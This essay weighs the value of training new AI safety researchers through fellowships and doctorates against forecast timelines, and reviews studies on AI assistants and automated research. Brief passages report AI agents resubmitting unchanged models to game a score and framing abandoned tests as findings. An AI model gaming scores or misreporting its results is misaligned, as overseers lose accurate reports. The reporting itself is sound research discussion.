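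Larger differences are easier to see, and MATS acts on them. Its advisers judge both the quality of research directions and applicants' ability to mentor. For winter 2024–25, it accepted 11 of 18 mentor applicants in oversight and control, but 7 of 24 in interpretability. The advisers may have been wrong about interpretability, and some of the difference may reflect the individuals who applied. But because far more mentors apply than MATS has places for, it can choose between topics without giving up on training. A mentor there can therefore seldom claim that a weak project was the only one available.

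### What the defence gets right

Most research fails, including research by experienced people on well-chosen problems. If a cohort has 20 independent projects, each with a one-in-ten chance of an important result, there is a 12% chance that all 20 fail. A funder shouldn't conclude from one failed cohort that the mentors chose badly. The chance that two such cohorts in a row fail is only 1.5%, so after a second failure the funder should doubt the one-in-ten estimate.

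Trainees also need to be wrong sometimes. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Neel Nanda tells researchers to expect dead ends and failed hypotheses. A fellow whose experiments all work gets little practice handling either. If a funder renews support only for mentors whose fellows produce useful results, mentors will give beginners projects that can hardly fail.

There is also a case for accepting a variety of projects. The AI Safety Camp organiser accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a coherent account of how it could help and a limited risk of harm. She thought there was a significant chance that nobody had yet thought of the solution to alignment, and that people explore only if they can follow their own ideas. A committee that approved only projects it found promising would probably reject some of the best ones.

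These are good reasons to tolerate failure, but they support only projects that would have mattered had they succeeded. A long shot at an important result has direct value from the start, however it turns out. Training has to be the whole justification only when even complete success would have helped nobody, and the fact that most research fails does not help justify such a project.

### Tests to apply before the project starts

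A mentor can guard against most of these errors by writing half a page before the project begins.

A proposal that cites training value should name the skill the trainee will gain and describe how someone will observe it. "Research experience" is too vague, because no result could contradict it. Lena's mentor could have written that she would learn to look for other explanations of a good score. He could have given her five old experiments with hidden flaws in week one and five different ones in week ten, and counted how many flaws she found each time. Ten experiments are too few to measure one person precisely, but if she found no more flaws the second time, he would have to explain why.

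Employers already observe research skills in similar ways. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) describes a paid three-day trial in which teams from consultancies implemented a method for making a model forget something. Two machine-learning researchers then independently scored each team's code, final report and group chat. Technical correctness counted for 40% of the score, rigour and reproducibility for 25%, and code quality and communication for 15% each, with up to 10% for extras. The trial was designed to select contractors, but a mentor could score a trainee on the same criteria before and after a fellowship. Research taste is harder to score in twelve weeks, but a trainee can at least record her predictions about which experiments will work and compare them with the results.

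In the half-page, the mentor should also name the best alternative and explain why they rejected it. Lena, for example, could have tested a detector that an audit team was about to use. If the team couldn't share its model until the autumn, that would be a good reason to do something else in the summer. If nobody had asked the team, the mentor should ask before the project starts. For skills such as debugging, the best alternative may be a tutorial rather than a project.

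A stopping point matters because people find it easier to invent a new justification than to abandon weeks of work. It should be a date or a result, such as another group publishing the same test. When that happened to Lena in week nine, she could have spent the last three weeks checking whether other published detectors also measured length. Fellows can drop a question without ending the fellowship, and doing so lets them practise deciding what to do next, the part of research they get to practise least.

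A final test is whether the mentor would defend the choice to the trainee in person, telling her what he expected the findings to be worth, what he expected her to learn, and which other project she could have had. If that conversation would embarrass him, he probably has a reason he hasn't written down, such as needing help with his own paper. The conversation won't expose a mentor who has convinced himself that a bad project is good, so he also needs to name an alternative that somebody else can check.

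### What to tell the trainee, the funder and the reader

AI Safety Camp requires project leaders to publish plans detailed enough for applicants to judge whether to join. Its organiser defends this by saying that participants are adults and can decide for themselves. That is partly right, but newcomers are poor judges of research plans and come in part to learn how to judge them. A plan should therefore include the leader's estimate of the project's chance of success, what earlier participants went on to do, and whether the project is mainly meant to produce findings or to teach. The participant who regretted joining might have chosen differently with that information.

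A funder needs to know which kind of value a project is for before paying for it, and how well it did on that measure afterwards. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019), which funded individuals working on AI risk and related problems, published a one-sentence description of each grant. One grant of $25,000 was for helping aspiring alignment researchers become productive, and one of $30,000 was for a research agenda, so readers could see that the first was for training and the second for findings. According to *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), the fund also explained each grant's purpose and its reasons for recommending it. The member most enthusiastic about a grant generally wrote the explanation, so donors heard mainly from its advocate. Some grantees don't want this openness, and Bergal, Habryka and colleagues' *Long-Term Future Fund*, a report on 34 grantees from late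 2021, mentions two who asked for no public report.

Programmes can report project results separately from what participants learned with almost no extra effort. *Learning by Collaborating in the Age of AI* (2026) reports on a mentoring pilot for academics and interns. It lists 17 projects, five of them ready for classroom use, and separately reports what participants felt they had gained. The measure of learning is weak, because 12 academics and seven interns only ticked the areas in which they felt more confident, and people can become more confident without becoming more able. But a funder can still see that the evidence for the projects is firmer than the evidence for the learning, which would be hidden if the programme merged the two into a single claim of success.

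Funders also need a way to check who made the judgments. MATS at first reported only how many advisers came from each field and type of employer, and one reader objected that these totals gave outsiders too little to audit. MATS had kept the names private to get honest ratings, but it then published most of the names, leaving out two advisers who preferred to stay anonymous. It kept individual ratings confidential, which seems a reasonable compromise.

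Readers of a paper want to know whether its claims are true, and what the researchers learned by doing the work is no evidence of that. A paper from a fellowship should therefore meet the same standard as any other, including saying plainly which comparisons nobody had time to run. Readers don't usually need to know that a funder hoped to train someone, but they do need to know if the training shaped the experiment. If Lena used a small model because she had only twelve weeks, she should say so, or others may assume she had a scientific reason and copy her.

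Weak papers also take up readers' time. If 200 researchers each spend half an hour on one, that adds up to 100 hours, or 0.05 research-years, which equals the value of the original project's findings. Once another group had published a better test, Lena needed to write only a short note warning that the detector had been measuring length, because other researchers could use nothing else from the project.

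## How the argument changes with the time left before transformative AI

Training researchers is useful only through the work they do later, so it is worth less the sooner that work stops mattering. People in the field usually place that point at the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the course of civilisation. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord describes it as AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science. He treats its arrival as the deadline for solving alignment.

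The horizon in the illustrative formula could end before transformative AI arrives, or after it if people still have useful work to do. Forecasts of its arrival are therefore only a rough guide to how long a trainee can contribute.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project publishes regular forecasts, mostly of when specific steps in automation will happen. One is the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave their individual forecasts for this step in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines many people's predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years*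 (2026) reports Metaculus's figures from early 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Early date | Median | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | January 2027 (10%) | November 2027 | April 2030 (90%) |
| Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2027 (10%) | January 2029 | January 2050 (90%) |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | June 2027 (10%) | January 2030 | October 2070 (90%) |
| Metaculus | AGI | 2029 (25%) | 2033 | – |
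| Ord | Transformative AI | – | 2038 | – |

Each percentage is the chance that the event happens by that date. Kokotajlo's and Ord's dates differ partly because they are forecasting different events, and a company could automate its coding years before AI transforms the world. Ord's median also doesn't show how unsure he is. He can't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

The group's timelines became much shorter in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though several AI companies now say they support one.

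The forecasters' main new evidence is a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the study covers one company, and outsiders can't fully check it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company "redacted a lot". The forecasters also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

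In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that they had helped write. But by November they thought the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of that scenario. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder also moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported a shift from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027. A doctoral student could have seen this estimate shift by about two years during her first year.

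Recent forecasts of slower AI progress have done badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to take short timelines seriously, though accurate predictions over 18 months don't guarantee accuracy over the next 20 years.

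### A break-even example

Maya, another invented graduate, can start alignment research now and achieve 0.6 research-years a year. Or she can do a five-year doctorate, achieving 0.3 a year while she studies and 1.2 a year afterwards. All these numbers are illustrative. If *H* is the horizon in years, and is longer than five, the two paths are equally good when

0.6*H* = (0.3 × 5) + 1.2(*H* − 5)

This gives a horizon of 7.5 years, by which time Maya would have completed 4.5 research-years with or without the doctorate. If she does the doctorate, she graduates 1.5 research-years behind and needs another 2.5 years to catch up.

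Maya doesn't know the horizon, so she considers three possibilities.

| Horizon | Chance | Direct work | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 40% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 years | 20% | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 20 years | 40% | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 6.2 | 8.7 |

The doctorate has a much higher expected value, even though the median horizon of six years is too short for it to be worthwhile. It loses 0.9 research-years if the horizon is three or six years but gains 7.5 if the horizon is 20, so it is better on average whenever the chance of a 20-year horizon is above about 11%.

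This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that Maya's output in direct work stays at 0.6 for 20 years, although people learn on the job. If five years of work would have raised it to 1.0, the doctorate's advantage would disappear. This assumption is the first premise of the argument, and a forecast of AI progress can't settle whether it is true.

### Why timing may matter less than it seems

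Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, made a similar calculation in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). The Metaculus question he used then had a median AGI date of July 2027. It gave a 41% chance of AGI coming more than six years later, and a 9% chance that its conditions had already been met. Lawsen divided 41 by the remaining 91 and concluded that delaying a career by six years would leave it with 45% of its value. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it made Maya slightly more than twice as effective.

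This calculation is cruder than Maya's table, because it gives a career the same value whether AGI arrives a month or 20 years after the career begins. But both show why a median shouldn't be treated as a deadline. Lawsen also told readers not to take the Metaculus numbers at face value. He thought the extra uncertainty should spread people's estimates over a wider range of dates, making it even less sensible to plan around a single year.

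He argued more broadly that doctorates and the people considering them vary so much that personal fit usually matters more than timing. Some careers also require a doctorate, or nearly do. Someone who wants one of these careers but goes straight to work has to take a different one, which may be better or worse for reasons unrelated to AI forecasts.

A commenter accepted most of this but objected to the title, arguing that if horizons have become shorter, fewer people should do doctorates, and those who do need a better fit to justify one. Lawsen replied that he doubted anyone should decide centrally how many people take each path. That doesn't answer the objection, because Maya also needs a better fit when she decides alone. With her original chances, a doctorate is worthwhile if it raises her later output above about 0.80. If the chance of a 20-year horizon falls to 10%, with 60% on three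 years and 30% on six, the threshold rises to about 1.23. A decent supervisor might be enough for her to reach 0.80, but she would need an excellent one to reach 1.23.

### Why a year of work may be worth more now

Another commenter accepted many of Lawsen's points but thought he had understated the urgency. In Lawsen's calculation, a year of work was equally valuable whenever it happened before AGI. The commenter guessed that the AI safety community was growing by over 40% a year, and might still be growing by 10–20% when the risk arrived. If so, a year spent building the community is worth roughly 10–20% more for each year earlier it happens. Early research can also be worth more because some of it has to be done in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year won't achieve nearly as much as ten people working for ten years.

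Suppose each year of Maya's work is worth five-sixths as much as the year before. Her first year counts in full, but her sixth, the first after the doctorate, counts for only 0.40, and her twentieth for 0.03. Direct work now comes out ahead, 2.5 to 2.1, with the same probabilities as before. At this rate, the doctorate would win only if the 20-year horizon had a probability of at least about 75%, compared with 11% when all years count equally.

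The better choice for Maya switches from the doctorate to direct work at a discount rate somewhere between 12% and 13% a year, well inside the commenter's range. Two people with identical forecasts could therefore reasonably disagree about her doctorate if one thinks work loses 10% of its value a year and the other thinks it loses 15%. At the 20% a year used for research in the Center for AI Safety's models, direct work would be clearly better.

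Lawsen thought several omitted considerations pointed the other way. People working just before AGI will know much better what it looks like. A research lead may become more useful as the field fills up with juniors who need direction, as the shortage of mentors suggests. And by doing a doctorate, Maya mainly gives up her least productive years, because she would have spent her first years learning the basics anyway. The commenter agreed that some work could become more valuable closer to AGI. So the right discount rate depends on the work, and should be higher for recruiting people into a growing field than for testing the most advanced models.

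The commenter also suggested acting as if horizons were shorter than one believes, because a small community can make more difference if AGI comes soon. For example, someone who thinks short, medium and long horizons are equally likely might want 70% of people to prepare for the short one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher labels a rough research note, examines this idea. It separates the probability of a horizon from its leverage, meaning how much good a given strategy would do if that horizon turned out to be correct.

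Forethought accepts that more people will be working on the risk if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027. But a longer wait also gives researchers time to train others and to understand the problem better. Forethought estimates that preventing an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case, because society would probably handle the other dangers of advanced AI better. Someone should therefore favour the 2027 case for its leverage only if they could reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more in that case. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet this condition.

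Many newcomers probably can't do much useful research without training. If Maya could achieve only 0.2 research-years a year without it, the doctorate would be better at every horizon, because she would achieve 0.3 even as a student. A short horizon is a strong reason for a capable researcher to avoid long training, but a much weaker one for somebody who can't yet do useful research. They should also consider work that needs less preparation.

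### Choosing across the whole distribution

Ryan Kidd of MATS had seen many newcomers adopt a short forecast and drop everything for research that might pay off quickly, sometimes without the skills to contribute to it. He proposed an exercise in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, which dates from 2023:

1. Write down how likely AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. Write down what you would do if you were certain of each date.
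3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe.
4. Multiply each estimate by the chance of its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

Maya would do direct work if she were certain that transformative AI was three or six years away, and a doctorate if she were certain it was 20 years away. Direct work scores 0.72 for each of the short horizons and the doctorate scores 7.8, so she should do the doctorate.

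Taken literally, this method scores each plan only at the date it was designed for. A plan that is never the best but always good can't win, because it never appears on the list. Maya should instead score every plan at every horizon and add up the results, as in her table. Kidd partly allows for this by suggesting that risk-averse people blend their plans, for instance by picking a project that could produce results soon and also prepares them for later work. He warns people not to adjust their forecasts to suit the plan they already prefer, and tells them to revisit the exercise often.

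One of Kidd's commenters thought transformative AI would most likely arrive within five years, so three dates spread over two decades were of little use to them. Kidd agreed that people could choose other dates. Another thought people overestimate how long it takes to become useful, since a few had contributed within their first year, although those few generally had a background in machine learning. A third often heard aspiring researchers say they were doing a doctorate because they would have no impact on a short horizon, and thought they were overlooking other work, such as governance and outreach.

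A fourth commenter applied a rule from the mathematics of search, that of spending about the first 37% of the available time exploring. With 15 years left, that allows between five and six years of training. But the commenter couldn't decide when the exploring had begun. Counting a computer science degree and a job in software, eight years out of 23 had already gone, which left less than one year for training. The rule is also a poor guide to how long anyone should train, because it is meant for picking the best of a series of offers that you can't go back to.

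### Changing course

So far Maya has had to choose once and keep to her choice. In practice she can leave a doctorate early or start one later. This flexibility has its own value, which economists call option value.

Suppose she learns after one year which of the three horizons is correct. If she began with the doctorate, she leaves unless the horizon is 20 years, and her expected total rises from 8.7 to 9.1. If she began with direct work, she starts a doctorate only if the horizon is 20 years, and her expected total rises from 6.2 to 9.0. With information this good, her first choice makes little difference to her expected total.

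Nobody will get information that good, and Lawsen pointed out that a long horizon is easier to discover in time than a short one. If the horizon is long, Maya will find out as the years pass without transformative AI, and she will still have time to react. But the first convincing evidence of a short horizon may be the arrival of transformative AI itself. Her option to leave a doctorate would then be worthless, because she would need a warning to use it.

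She could therefore work for three years, then start a doctorate if transformative AI hasn't arrived. She needs no forecast beyond her original chances to make this plan.

| Plan | All years count equally | Each year worth 1/1.2 of the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work throughout | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Doctorate immediately | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| Three years of work, then a doctorate | 8.3 | 2.4 |

The third plan isn't the best in either column, but it comes close in both, so it suits someone who can't decide how quickly work loses value. Someone who followed Kidd's exercise literally would overlook it. The plan also lets Maya find out whether she likes research before she commits five years to it, as one of Kidd's commenters recommended.

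Putting off a doctorate has a practical drawback because, as Lawsen noted, it is easier to drop out of one than to get into one. A university that offers Maya a place this year may not offer her one in three years, and by then she may be unwilling to take the pay cut. Deferring her place could help, if the university allows it.

Warnings do sometimes come, and METR's study of Anthropic was one. If a doctoral student believes the study, she can do the most useful part of her thesis sooner or look for a job now. But the same forecasters seemed to have evidence of slower progress in February. Leaving a doctorate is hard to reverse, so she needs stronger evidence to leave than to change her topic.

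### Three months, one year or five

Shorter training can be worthwhile with less time left before transformative AI. Maya's other options in the table are a three-month fellowship and a year in a research job chosen for its good supervision. With the fellowship, she achieves 0.05 research-years in total during the three months and 0.7 a year afterwards. With the job, she achieves 0.4 in the first year and 0.8 a year afterwards. These values are also invented.

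| Path | Lost during training | Yearly gain afterwards | Break-even horizon | Total over 3 years | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work | – | – | – | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Fellowship | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.25 years | 2.0 | 13.9 |
| Research job | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2 years | 2.0 | 15.6 |
| Doctorate | 1.50 | 0.60 | 7.5 years | 0.9 | 19.5 |

The fellowship and the job are good choices for Maya at all three of her horizons, while the doctorate is a good choice only at the longest. She can also combine them by starting with the fellowship, which commits her for only a few months and may show her whether longer training is worthwhile.

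The fellowship looks less safe for the field because the table leaves out the mentor's time. If mentoring takes 0.2 research-years, as in the original illustration, the break-even horizon rises from 1.25 to 3.25 years. If the yearly gain is also only 0.057, the middle estimate from the NIH comparison, the horizon rises to about 5.5 years. A funder who expects the horizon to end in 2028 should therefore be wary even of three-month projects that are worth doing only for the training. Supervising a doctorate also takes time, so a funder comparing the two should count the supervisor's time in both.

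### Useful findings during training

Maya's doctorate does badly on short horizons mainly because she achieves so little as a student. Lawsen argued against treating those years as a simple delay, because he thought a doctorate is usually more like an entry-level research job than further schooling, although students on American programmes may spend a year or two partly in classes. He thought Alex Turner's thesis deserved some credit, and Collin Burns published an influential paper in the second year of his doctorate. Both were exceptional students, so Maya can't assume that she would do as well.

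She can still choose a more useful thesis topic. Suppose it lets her achieve 0.5 research-years a year as a student, with no loss of training. The doctorate then breaks even at about 5.8 years instead of 7.5. When each year is worth 1/1.2 of the one before, the better topic also reverses the result again, and the doctorate beats direct work by 2.8 to 2.5.

A project's direct value matters more the less time is left, since findings can be useful as soon as they are published. Lawsen didn't rule out doing a doctorate purely to build skills, but he thought it looked worse if AGI might come very soon.

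Useful topics may be hardest to find in that case. Lawsen suspected that short horizons are most likely if companies can reach AGI by scaling up something like their current systems, which are harder for academics to study than for company researchers. Before accepting a place, Maya could ask the supervisor which models she could work with and who would use any result she had in her second year.

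## What trainees learn when AI systems do junior work

Maya assumed in her calculations that a researcher's skills stay useful until transformative AI arrives. AI systems could make some of those skills redundant sooner, because they can already write code and run experiments, which is much of what a junior researcher does. A trainee who hands this work over may also learn less from her project. She loses little if nobody will need to do the task by hand again, but she may miss out on a skill she will need for the rest of her career.

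### Learning with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software engineers, most of them junior, learn Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. All of them used Python regularly, but none knew Trio. They had 35 minutes to build two features, and were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the correct answer on request. They all knew they would take a quiz afterward without AI.

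According to Anthropic, engineers who used the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who didn't use it averaged 67%. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions. Engineers without AI made more errors during the task, and the researchers suspect that fixing them was good practice.

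Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Engineers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
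| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

The 12 engineers in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than those who had no AI. Even though these 12 kept thinking while they used the assistant, they could still have learned less than they would have without it. Engineers with AI chose how to use it, and the stronger ones may have asked better questions. If so, these 12 should have scored clearly higher than the group without AI, which also included weaker engineers.

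Two later trials found similar losses. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 55 computing students who solved three short problems with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT users' code scored 89%, against 69% for the others, but they scored 41%, against 53%, on questions about the work afterwards. The gap was about the same two days later. Some questions were about details of the submitted code, though, which people remember less well if they didn't write it.

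*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent that edits files itself, which is closer to the way many researchers now work. In the study, 54 students built a variation on tic-tac-toe with either the agent or a chatbot that offered only short, general snippets. Students who used the agent got more of the game working but understood their own code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. With the agent, novices also submitted code as accurate as experts', so a mentor couldn't have told from the finished game who understood it.

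Everyone then had to extend their game without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, apparently because they started with more working code. They did worse once the researchers adjusted for this head start. But the agent had caused the head start, so the adjusted result is less reliable than a plain comparison of the two randomly assigned groups.

Other trials have found no harm, or even a benefit. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the evidence and describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. The effect seems to depend on what the AI supplies. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 school students, an AI tutor raised scores in mathematics practice by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave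 hints instead of solutions helped more during practice and did not detectably lower exam scores.

None of these trials followed anyone through a research project. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a result that may be relevant to research. In its first experiment, 354 people worked on fraction problems, and some could get a solution just by typing "answer?". Once the help was gone, those people did worse and gave up more readily. Patience was the main thing the Glasgow physicists learned from their Moscow visitor, so losing it would be serious. But the whole experiment took about 13 minutes, which is too short to predict what happens over a fellowship.

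### What automated researchers can do

Two studies from summer 2026 give opposite impressions of whether junior researchers' skills will still be needed, although both mainly used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used an AI model to search for ways of correcting ten faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Five copies worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour and received a score, then used what it had learned in the next attempt. The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the small model's original behaviour and a perfect result. Methods that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities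 didn't count. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test that the copies had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human proposals closed 20%.

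Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. The automated figure is also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. A fellow's project is mostly trying things and changing them, so the study doesn't show how a fellow would have done. It is better evidence that AI systems can search cheaply through many methods when a computer can score each one. Running a copy cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

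*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one on controlling the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model faces data unlike the data it was built for. An agent had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed its work.

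The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents abandoned ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and presented the negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Each agent finished with more than half its running budget unused. These are mostly failures of scoping and research taste, the skills researchers learn most slowly.

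Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and already had their own answers to the questions. But a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes when it tried one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which may not have these weaknesses, so planning a five-year doctorate around them would be risky.

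### Whether judgment can survive without execution

These results may mean that judgment is becoming more valuable and execution less so. Employers interviewed by MATS also expected less demand for execution by junior staff. If agents can do the engineering but can't recognise a bad question, a researcher who can recognise one is more useful than before, because she can direct many experiments at once. Training should then concentrate on choosing questions and checking results. Agents could also speed up that training, since a fellow who once had time for one question in twelve weeks might pursue several and find out sooner which were worth asking.

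In the illustrative formula, the project raised the trainee's output by 0.10 research-years a year. Suppose 0.06 of this came from better execution and 0.04 from better judgment. If AI makes the better execution worthless, her better judgment must become about 1.4 times as valuable for the project to break even, with everything else in the formula unchanged. If she can apply that judgment to three times as much research, her gain rises to 0.12 and the project is worth more than before.

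One result from Chen and colleagues counts against this reading. They started 30 automated runs with a human researcher's idea and let the AI choose the direction in another 30, and the human ideas made no difference to performance. So AI may need little human guidance once somebody has chosen the fault and built a way to measure it. Much of alignment research has no such measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that humans and agents could both miss errors in this kind of work and become wrongly confident that a system is safe. Good judgment is most valuable in this kind of work and hardest to teach, because nobody can be sure of the right answer.

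On the opposing view, people acquire judgment by doing the work themselves, so handing it to AI disrupts their training. Lena discovered what her lie detector was measuring when she looked at how the true and false answers differed. If an agent had given her the 97% score with a tidy graph, she might never have looked. The Trio experiment is consistent with this worry, because the engineers who used AI fell furthest behind on debugging, a skill needed to check an agent's work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) makes a similar argument about doctorates, in which writing and data analysis are a large part of the training. AI may let more people produce a paper without making them able to do the research behind it.

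This argument is strongest for work that is new to the trainee. After her first year, Nadia learned almost nothing from making test models, and the Glasgow physicists gained nothing from pumping for a long time before exploratory runs. An agent could take over such tasks and leave trainees more time for work that teaches them something.

Apprenticeship could also break down because experts no longer need the help. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices learn by working beside experts and provide labour in return. When machines take over some of that labour, the best experts need fewer novices. More novices then learn from less skilled experts, so the best methods spread more slowly even if just as many novices have jobs. The result reverses if automation saves the best experts so much supervision time that they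 take on more novices.

Alignment mentors volunteer partly because fellows help with their research, so some may come to prefer an AI agent that costs $4 an hour. In Ide's model, novices can't pay experts with money because they have none and can't borrow against their future earnings. In alignment, charitable funders could pay mentors directly for teaching if they start to lose interest.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

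Fan points out that the trials have randomised which AI tool people get, but never whether the person or the AI does the thinking. Most of the trials also test participants without access to AI, so they may penalise participants for lacking a skill they will never need. A better trial would randomly assign trainees to do the same research exercise by hand or with an AI agent, then test several skills some months later.

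| Later test | If judgment can be learned without execution | If judgment grows out of execution |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging an experiment without AI | Agent users do worse | Agent users do worse |
| Finding the flaw in an agent's experiment | Agent users do as well or better | Agent users do worse |
| Choosing which question to pursue | Agent users do as well or better | Agent users do worse |

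Both readings predict the same result for unaided coding, which is closest to what the existing programming trials measured, so the other two tests would be more informative. One of the rejected papers from the study by Kirgis and colleagues is public, and the second test could use it, with the expert's review as an answer key. Choosing questions is harder to score because it may take years to learn which choice was right.

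Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 64 people in each of the two groups, slightly more in total than MATS's summer 2026 cohort. A third group could use the agent but write down a prediction before each experiment and explain the result afterwards. If these trainees judged research as well as those who had worked by hand, a fellowship could let agents do the coding without giving up the training.

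### What fellowships changed in 2026

Fellowships have published little about how they are adapting. The clearest change is that some fellows now build the systems that could take over part of a fellow's work. Chen and colleagues did their study through the Anthropic Fellows Program. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, another project from that programme, describe an agent that corrects safety failures in language models with very little human help. The Trio experiment came from the same programme, according to Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*

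People still have many decisions to make in projects like these. For example, Chen and colleagues had to define what counted as cheating, and they confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

Changes in admissions are harder to attribute to automation. MATS forbids applicants to use a language model to write any part of their application unless a particular test allows it, and may disqualify those who do. It also discourages people who mainly want "tightly scoped tasks with well-defined answers", the tasks AI systems handle best. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS invites technical applicants with no machine-learning experience if they reason well. But it had already asked unconventional applicants for strong reasoning in its summer 2026 call, so this invitation may not be a response to AI.

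Fellows' computing budgets rose from $12,000 for twelve weeks in summer 2026 ($1,000 a week) to $8,000 a month in MATS's autumn cohort (about $1,850 a week). Fellows could spend the extra money on agents, but they could equally spend it on larger experiments of the usual kind.

TARDIS, a scientific software project outside alignment, addresses learning more directly. Its *AI and LLM Usage Policy* lets contributors with mentors use AI if they disclose it, but disqualifies anyone who can't explain the AI-generated code they submit. An alignment mentor could do something similar at the weekly meeting by asking the fellow how she knows that one number in her results is right.
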